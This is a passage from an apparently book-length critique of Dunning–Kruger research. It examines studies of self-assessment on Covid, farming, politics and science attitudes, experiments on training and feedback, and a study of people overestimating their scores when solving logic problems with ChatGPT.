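McIntosh's team uses an earlier Covid study to show how subtraction misleads. In *Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise in the Era of COVID-19* (2021), Claessens, Keita-Perse and colleagues surveyed people who came to a Monaco hospital for antibody tests in May and June 2020. The visitors answered nine questions about Covid, said how certain they were of each answer, and rated their Covid expertise from 0 to 10. The analysis covers 2,403 people (McIntosh's team gives 2,043, apparently by swapping two digits).

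Self-ratings averaged 6.9 and barely changed with knowledge. They correlated with scores at only .06. The table shows each person's score subtracted from 6.9, as if everyone had given the average rating.

| Right answers out of 9 | Score | Self-rating | Apparent overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 69% | +47 |
| 4 | 44% | 69% | +25 |
| 6 | 67% | 69% | +2 |
| 8 | 89% | 69% | −20 |

The last column shows a textbook Dunning–Kruger pattern even though everybody gave the same answer. McIntosh's team puts the average score at about 35% for the bottom quarter and about 55% for the top quarter. The contrast is larger in the original figures, where nobody in the bottom group got more than two answers (22%) right.

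The ratings also weren't predictions of a quiz score. More than half the visitors were health professionals, and two thirds thought their job gave them above-average knowledge. A nurse comparing herself with the public could reasonably rate her knowledge 7 out of 10 and still struggle with questions about a virus discovered only a few months earlier.

The same visitors showed more insight when they judged single answers. Their certainty correlated .32 with the number of right answers, so the least informed were the least sure. Claessens and colleagues wrote that these people assessed their skills poorly but did doubt their knowledge.

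Subtracting knowledge from confidence can also create a link between overconfidence and an attitude. If the researchers in the British survey had put the two on a common scale and measured overconfidence this way, the three correlations above imply that it would have correlated with scepticism at about +.12, even though sceptics were less confident than other people. Teovanović and colleagues, whose 2021 study McIntosh's team criticises, did subtract knowledge from self-ratings. They found a link of the same size between overestimating one's knowledge and ignoring Covid guidelines. Their result may therefore show only that people who knew less followed the guidelines less.

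### Nine questions about German farming

Asking people how confident they are in each answer doesn't solve the problem if researchers then subtract their score from their confidence. For *Do opinion leaders know more?*, Gabriel and Bitsch (2026) asked 2,022 German adults whether nine statements about farming were true, and how sure they were of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. On average, people got 64% right and were 70% sure. The researchers classed 1,045 people, just over half, as overconfident because their average confidence was more than 5 points above their score.

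Confidence stayed between 66% and 74% at every level of knowledge, and its correlation with knowledge was only .07. Knowledge correlated −.78 with the gap between confidence and score, which looks like a very strong Dunning–Kruger pattern. As in Monaco, nearly all of that pattern comes from subtracting varying scores from nearly constant ratings.

The low correlation of .07 isn't good evidence of poor insight either. If all 2,022 people had been equally likely to get each statement right, luck would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is about what it was. The quiz therefore hardly separated people who knew more from people who were luckier. It may have hidden some real differences, because people who answer "true" when unsure gain on the true statements and lose on the false ones.

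Luck also inflates the count of overconfident people. If everyone had known the same amount and had correctly felt 64% sure, about 42% would still have got five or fewer answers right, and the 5-point rule would have classed that 42% as overconfident.

The survey did find some overconfidence that luck can't explain. Only 43% of people knew it was false that Germany produces less pork than it needs, and only 41% knew it was false that one farmer feeds more than 1,000 people. People would have done better by guessing, yet they were 68% sure of their answers about pork and 66% sure of their answers about farmers. This resembles Dunning's compound-interest example, but here much of the population shared the false beliefs.

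Gabriel and Bitsch also asked people how much they led conversations about farming and food. The most outspoken fifth knew about as much as the least outspoken fifth, getting 64% of their answers right compared with 63%. But they were more confident, 77% sure of their answers compared with 64%. Luck averages out in groups of 404, so the outspoken group was overconfident.

### Politics

Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, found little sign of the Dunning–Kruger pattern in political knowledge. Over 11 semesters between 2018 and 2023, 1,985 students in an introductory politics course took a 42-question test and rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 to 10, where 10 meant feeling able to run a presidential campaign. They got about 60% right and rated their knowledge modestly. About a third happened to take the test before rating themselves, and they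 rated themselves no lower than the others did. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, quotes Hall as saying that people asked what they know about politics are likely to answer "not much".

That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers calculated overconfidence. In one analysis, they converted test scores and self-ratings to z-scores, which measure how far each person is from the group's average. Z-scores always average zero, so the average gap between the two would be zero even if students greatly overrated themselves. In the other analysis, they sorted students into fifths by score and by self-rating and compared the two, which has almost the same effect. The near-zero gap shows that overconfidence changed little between semesters, but not that students judged themselves accurately. To show that, researchers would have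 to measure how closely individual ratings follow individual scores.

Earlier studies found a lot of overconfidence. In Social Science Space's *Americans Knowledge Deficit and Confidence Surplus About Politics* (2022), the political scientist Ian Anson says he asked 1,209 people how well they had done on a politics quiz. About 70% were overconfident, and many who thought they were among the best were among the worst. Hall and Smith suggest that people assume they beat the average on a quiz they have just taken but are humbler about their general knowledge. The Monaco visitors don't fit this explanation, because nearly 80% of them rated their general expertise above average. The wording of the scale may matter more, since few students can picture themselves running a presidential campaign.

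Erika Fulton and colleagues asked 216 US adults 60 questions about politics and 20 about general knowledge, and had them rate their confidence after each answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* that the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest among the lowest scorers. Conservatives and people who like quick, definite answers also tended to be more overconfident, though liberals and conservatives who knew a lot about politics judged themselves about equally well. The largest group of participants was underconfident or well calibrated.

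Press coverage misstated this finding. Stewart-Williams's *The People Most Confident in Their Political Views Know the Least* replaces "most overconfident" with "most confident". Someone who is 60% sure and 40% right is more overconfident than someone who is 85% sure and 85% right, but less confident. Wilkins writes that the most *outspoken* people know the least in *Damning Political Research Finds That the People With the Least Understanding*, but Fulton's team tested knowledge and confidence, not how much people talk about politics.

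Other studies connect overconfidence with stubborn or hostile views. Anson's overconfident respondents did not change their attitudes after he warned them about political falsehoods. *Political overconfidence worsens polarization in online debates* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people who overestimated their political knowledge reacted more negatively to opponents online and became more hostile towards them over time. But people who overestimate their knowledge usually know less than others, so the hostility might come from ignorance rather than confidence. Researchers can separate the two by analyzing knowledge and confidence as distinct variables instead of combining them into a single measure of the gap between them.

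### Strong opponents of a scientific consensus

One study supports the popular claim that people who know the least think they know the most. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, Light et al. (2022) studied seven issues on which scientists largely agree, as well as Covid vaccines, masks and social distancing. The people most opposed to the consensus scored lowest on knowledge tests but rated their own knowledge highest. The ratings themselves rose with opposition, so the result can't have come from subtracting test scores from self-ratings. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* reports something similar for Covid and colds. People who knew more about the viruses rated their knowledge lower, though they may have been more aware of how much scientists still don't know.

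These results seem to contradict the British survey, but two differences between the studies could explain this. Light et al. looked at the strongest opponents, who were almost absent from the British survey. Also, people's ratings of their own knowledge of vaccines may partly express their opinion of vaccines. A person who rejects official advice after watching hours of videos may sincerely claim to understand vaccines well, yet be unsure whether viruses can reproduce on a table. Asking strong opponents to rate both their knowledge of vaccines and their confidence in specific answers would show whether they are more confident in general or only about the issue they care about.

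Lisi (2023), in *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic*, measured metacognitive efficiency, which the British survey of sceptics did not. In April 2021, 1,689 adults in Great Britain judged 14 statements about Covid and 14 about general science, and rated their confidence. Their efficiency was 0.98 for general science but 0.82 for Covid, so their confidence reflected less of what they knew about Covid. They also knew more about Covid (a d′ of 1.67 against 1.05). Guggenmos found that efficiency falls as d′ rises, but this would account for only about 0.05 of the 0.16 difference in efficiency.

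People with lower efficiency on Covid were less willing to accept a vaccine and less supportive of restrictions, even after Lisi adjusted for knowledge, education, income and voting. Poor insight may feed scepticism, but as with the autism test, the quiz may have partly measured the attitude it was supposed to explain. Its true statements tended to favour health measures and its false ones to discourage them. Someone certain that vaccines damage fertility would therefore make a confident mistake, which lowers efficiency, and would also be likely to refuse the vaccine. Lisi acknowledges that the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

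Efficiency on general science did not reliably predict any of the attitudes, though it should have if sceptics were generally bad at judging their own knowledge. The link between efficiency and attitudes was specific to Covid, which suggests that particular false or doubtful beliefs about the disease matter more than a general lack of insight.

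## Whether teaching, feedback and practice improve self-assessment

Professors' self-assessment errors varied less than students', but professors differ from students in too many ways for this to show that learning improves self-assessment. Experiments in which researchers teach some people and not others are better evidence.

### Ten minutes of logic

The 140 students in the 1999 card experiment solved ten problems and estimated how they had done. Kruger and Dunning then picked half of them at random to spend ten minutes reading a packet on how to test rules like the ones on the cards. The other half spent that time on an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students judged whether each of their answers was right and made new estimates. The table shows results for the 37 students in the bottom quarter.

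| | Truth | Trained (19): before | Trained: after | Untrained (18): before | Untrained: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile for logical ability | 13 | 55 | 44 | 55 | about 55 |
| Percentile for the test | 13 | 51 | 32 | 55 | about 55 |
| Problems right out of 10 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The trained students still ranked themselves too high, but they now knew that they had got almost everything wrong. On average, they could tell whether an answer was right or wrong for 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students. The training packet also helped the top quarter, who raised their estimated test percentile from 78 to 87, close to the true 90.

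Students were randomly assigned to read the packet or not, and both groups had equally low scores, so regression to the mean can't explain these results. The best students became more confident after reading the packet, so students weren't simply taking it as a hint that they had done badly.

The experiment shows that people who learn the right rule can see where they broke it. This supports the dual-burden account's claim that solving a problem and checking the solution draw on the same knowledge. But the packet worked like an answer key, and a noise-plus-bias theorist would also expect people to lower their estimates once they can mark their own tests. Kruger and Dunning wrote that "the incompetent had become experts", but they did not give the students new problems, so they could not show that anyone had improved at solving problems or judging new answers.

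The ability ratings are odd for the same reason. If the packet turned weak students into experts, it raised their ability, yet they rated that ability lower than before. They were probably rating how well they had done on the test rather than what they could now do.

Kruger and Dunning also argued that training worked by improving metacognitive skill, which they measured by how many of their own answers students judged correctly. Once they controlled for this measure, training no longer predicted how much the bottom quarter overestimated themselves. But for people with almost no right answers, the measure is nearly the same as the overestimate, so the analysis is largely circular. Students who average 0.3 right answers and claim 1.0 have wrongly accepted 0.7, and so have judged 9.3 of ten correctly, which is exactly the trained students' average.

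Because a single rule solves all ten card problems, they are also unusually easy to teach, whereas a ten-minute packet could not teach someone grammar or medicine.

### A little learning

In everyday life, people learn gradually, and their confidence may rise before their skill does. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Sanchez and Dunning ran four experiments in which people learned a new task, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect clues, and learners were told after every case whether they had been right, according to *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), an article Dunning co-wrote, reposted by Hot Air.

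The learners were slightly underconfident at first. Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse* reports that they were right 55% of the time but thought they were right 50% of the time. After a few cases, their confidence rose sharply while their accuracy improved slowly. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble" and attribute it to learners forming theories too eagerly from too few cases. Later cases challenged those theories, and confidence levelled off for a while before rising again.

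Learners can easily fall into this through luck. If learners use a rule that gives the right diagnosis 60% of the time, about a third of them will see it succeed in at least four of their first five cases, and they could reasonably conclude that it works at least 80% of the time. Those whose rule failed will probably try another, so the rules that people keep will tend to be ones that have done better so far than they would in the long run.

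Complete novices were cautious and confidence did not crash after its early peak, so the result does not fit the popular "Mt. Stupid" graph. It fits the dual-burden account better, since Kruger and Dunning had said that people need some knowledge before they can form a confident wrong answer.

Sanchez and Dunning also compared self-rated and actual financial knowledge across age groups. Self-ratings rose steeply among young adults, stayed level through middle age and rose again late in life, while actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily. But comparing people of different ages can't separate the effect of experience from differences between generations.

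Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, tested the effect of brief instruction. They randomly divided 86 American undergraduates into three groups. One group received no medical information, another studied a sheet of diseases and their symptoms for five minutes and then gave it back, and the third could consult the sheet throughout. Students then diagnosed six invented patients, choosing among four diseases and rating their confidence from 25% to 100%. They repeated both steps twice for each patient as new symptoms appeared.

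In a follow-up, the same students diagnosed six new patients, and this time could choose whether to see more symptoms. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the three stages, and the share of cases in which students asked to see more.

| | No sheet (30) | Sheet for five minutes (27) | Sheet throughout (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, first six patients | 16 points | 33 points | 6 points |
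| Overconfidence, next six patients | 19 points | 31 points | 12 points |
| Asked for a second set of symptoms | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for a third set | 45% | 33% | 61% |

For the first six patients, students who had studied the sheet briefly were more overconfident than those who had never seen it, by 16 or 17 points, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. More than half of that gap came from worse diagnoses. The students who had studied briefly were 9 points less accurate, so only about 7 points can come from higher confidence. Perhaps they half-remembered a list of overlapping symptoms and trusted it too much. For the next six patients, the gap in overconfidence was 12 points and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so most of the gap must come from higher confidence. Those cases are better evidence that brief instruction makes people more confident without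 making them more accurate.

The statistical test is too lenient because it treats the 86 students as about 250 independent observations, apparently by counting each student's three stages separately. The overconfidence result is probably large enough to survive a stricter test, but the 9-point drop in accuracy may not be. The third group also provides little evidence about the effect of learning more, because its students could consult the sheet but had not gained deeper knowledge. When diagnosing the first six patients, they were no more accurate than the students who never saw the sheet, but they were about 11 points less confident. Having the sheet in front of them may have reminded them how many diseases share the same symptoms.

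### What feedback can teach

The zombie experiments gave quick, clear feedback, and beginners still became overconfident. People also need feedback on many judgments to tell whether they are overconfident. If someone says they are 80% sure on 20 occasions, they should be right about 16 times. Someone who is right only 70% of the time will average 14, and luck often produces a difference of two. Over 400 occasions, the expected totals are 320 and 280, and luck will almost never produce a difference that large.

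Weather forecasting is the usual example of a job that provides a lot of feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and within a few years has hundreds of results to check. Forecasters' stated chances of rain tend to match how often it rains.

Doctors and psychologists often don't learn whether they were right. A patient who doesn't come back may have recovered or gone to someone else. Hong and colleagues describe a 1965 study by Oskamp in which clinicians diagnosed one patient in stages, reading more of the case history each time. Their confidence rose a lot, but their accuracy rose only a little. In 1959, Goldberg compared clinicians with different amounts of experience and found that those with more experience did not always have better-calibrated confidence. The two studies had only 32 and 22 participants, respectively.

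The contrast between the professions suggests, but doesn't prove, that practice improves calibration only when people find out the results. Forecasters also start from computer models that give them probabilities, and tomorrow's rain may be easier to predict than a patient's illness.

Kruger and Dunning wondered why students who had been tested for years had not learned how their abilities compared with those of others. They suggested that people rarely hear from others that they are bad at something. They also noted that failure is harder to interpret than success. Success normally requires skill, effort and some luck, whereas a lack of any one of these can cause failure. A student with a poor mark can therefore blame too little effort or bad luck rather than a lack of skill.

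Exams give students regular feedback, and teachers can ask them to predict each mark and compare the prediction with the result. The psychology exams that Ehrlinger and colleagues studied can be used to estimate how much this could improve self-assessment. On average, students overestimated their marks by 3.5 points out of 40, and marks on two exams five weeks apart correlated at .50. The published averages imply a standard deviation in marks of about 5 points.

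If every student had predicted their second mark by repeating their first, and the two exams were equally hard, the average error would have been zero and the class's optimism would have disappeared. But the errors would have had a standard deviation of 5 points, no better than if everyone had guessed the class average. The best use of the first mark, guessing halfway between it and the class average, would have reduced the standard deviation only to 4.3. Students who scored worst on the first exam would have underestimated themselves by repeating their mark, because some of their bad luck would not have recurred.

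Feedback on total scores can quickly correct students' shared bias while teaching each of them little about their own ability. A classroom trial that reports only the average error may therefore show a large improvement when students have learned only what a typical mark is. To show more than that, researchers need to report the spread of error or test whether students became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

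In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 704 people to five groups, four of which worked with some form of AI assistant. One of these four also received what the researchers call metacognitive feedback, another a reward based on effort, and a third both. Participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test and rated their confidence in their answers.

| Group | People | Average signed error (questions) | Spread of error |
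|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | −0.93 | 1.63 |
| AI only | 137 | −0.53 | 1.60 |
| AI and metacognitive feedback | 144 | −0.60 | 1.71 |
| AI and effort-based reward | 138 | −0.68 | 1.67 |
| AI, feedback and reward | 139 | −0.55 | 1.56 |

Every group underestimated its score, and the differences between groups were not significant. Feedback did not reduce the average error or the spread of errors. Given the size of the groups, the result is hard to reconcile with an average improvement of more than about a third of a question over using AI alone. The groups also did not differ significantly in metacognitive sensitivity, although the researchers could calculate it for only 401 people because the others got every question right or every question wrong. Feedback did lead people to hand less of their thinking over to the assistant.

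A single session may be too short to improve self-assessment, and six questions are a noisy measure of it. If someone has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of 1.1 questions, which would account for almost half the variance in these errors. But receiving marks over a longer period does not seem to be enough either, since the weak students Karaca and colleagues followed kept overpredicting their grades throughout a semester.

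Nuhfer and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that self-assessment can be taught. They cite a 2006 study by Isaacson and Fujita in which the most successful students predicted their test results more accurately and were more willing to adjust their confidence to match them. But because that study compared successful students with less successful ones, it can't show whether learning from results made them successful or whether students who are good at a subject find their marks easier to predict.

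### From one skill to another

If self-assessment is a general ability, someone who judges their own grammar accurately should also judge their own logic accurately. Teaching people to assess themselves in one subject should then help them assess themselves in others. Kruger and Dunning's experiment could not test this, because they measured self-assessment only on the card problems they had taught.

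The same group of people can, on average, judge one ability accurately and misjudge another. Participants in Hofer and colleagues' study judged their spatial intelligence accurately on average but underestimated their numerical intelligence. In Lisi's British survey, people's confidence reflected their knowledge more closely for general science than for Covid. If self-assessment were a general ability, the people who judged themselves best on one subject would also tend to do so on the other, but neither comparison shows whether they did.

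Researchers can test whether self-assessment is specific to each skill by correlating people's metacognitive efficiency on two different tasks, but the measure is noisy. Rahnev found that even with 400 answers per person, efficiency on a task correlated only weakly with efficiency on the same task on another day. Two different tasks could hardly correlate more strongly than that, even if one ability governed both. A low correlation between tasks is therefore weak evidence that self-assessment is specific to each skill, unless the study collected a great many answers.

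Confidence can also carry over from one subject to another when insight into one's own ability does not. Someone who is generally sure of themselves will rate themselves highly on every task, so they will look well calibrated on tasks they are good at and overconfident on the rest. Similar confidence across tasks is therefore evidence of temperament, not self-knowledge.

Evidence that intelligence or education improves accuracy outside a person's own field is even weaker. The most able British schoolchildren recognised their ability slightly better than a linear trend would predict, but they were judging schoolwork, at which they excelled. The confidence of Goldberg's experienced clinicians was not always better calibrated, even within their own profession.

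### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Researchers can raise people's scores without teaching them anything by giving them an AI assistant. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, used the same 20 law-school logic problems as Jansen and colleagues. In one experiment, 246 Americans worked on the problems with ChatGPT and had to send it at least one message per problem. In another, 245 people did the same and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised people in the second experiment extra money for accurate estimates of their own performance, but gave everyone the same 50p.

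| | People | Average score | Average estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, first experiment | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | +3.5 |
| With ChatGPT, second experiment | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 |
| Alone, second experiment | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 |
| Alone, Jansen and colleagues | 3,543 | 9.5 | 10.9 | +1.4 |

Fernandes and colleagues concluded that AI improved people's scores but left them overestimating themselves by about four questions. However, the unaided group in the second experiment overestimated its score by just as much. The ChatGPT users look far more overconfident than Jansen's participants, but the unaided group is the better comparison because the researchers recruited both groups in the same way and made them the same promise. Using ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and estimates by 3.5, so on average people allowed almost exactly the right amount for the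 help they were getting.

Metacognitive sensitivity hardly changed either. The researchers measured it as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means no insight. It was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without.

With AI, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves the most, though the usual pattern shrank, and Fernandes and colleagues also reported that the Dunning–Kruger effect had disappeared. In the first experiment, the bottom group overestimated its score by 4.5 questions, and the groups above it by 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7. In the second, the bottom group's overestimate exceeded the top group's by 0.73 standard deviations with ChatGPT and 1.42 without it.

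The claim that the effect vanished comes from a statistical model:

expected share of right answers = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the group's shared optimism, σ is the noise in the group's self-assessments, and Φ turns the result into a proportion. A σ above 1 makes estimates rise more slowly than skill. The researchers counted the effect as present only if b was above 0 and σ was above 1. For unaided people, σ was 1.78 in Jansen's data and 1.53 in the second experiment. With ChatGPT, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1.

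However, even with a σ of 1, the weakest people overestimate themselves most. With the b of 0.45 from the first experiment, someone who can solve half the problems expects to solve 67%, and someone who can solve 80% expects to solve 90%. The model also gives everyone in a group the same σ, so it can't show whether weak reasoners are worse than strong ones at judging themselves, as the dual-burden account claims.

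The model's treatment of luck also fits these data badly, because it assumes that all problems are equally hard. If they were, and everyone were equally good, about 11 of the 246 people in the first experiment would have scored 17 or more by luck. Nobody scored above 16, presumably because ChatGPT failed on the same few problems for most people. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than people scored with its help. About 59% of participants said they relied on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the reply.

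These people were mostly estimating how good ChatGPT was. After the test, they thought on average that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems alone, though this figure is slightly inflated because some answers must have been above 20, which is impossible. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that the quality of people's work is no longer a guide to their competence, because a novice can now use AI to produce work that looks like an expert's. But the ChatGPT experiments don't test whether people misjudge their own competence as a result, since the main question was how many problems they had solved using the AI. The experiments used GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. If the assistant had solved 18 of the 20 problems, the same estimates would have been about right or too low, without any change in people's insight.

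The press release about the research, published as HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* and Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, emphasises that people who knew more about AI were more overconfident. People's ratings of their own technical understanding of AI did correlate with overestimation, at .21 in one experiment and .20 in the other, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. The ratings were unrelated to their scores. But because people rated themselves, their actual understanding is unknown. People who rate themselves highly on one questionnaire tend to do so on another, and that tendency alone could produce a correlation of this size.
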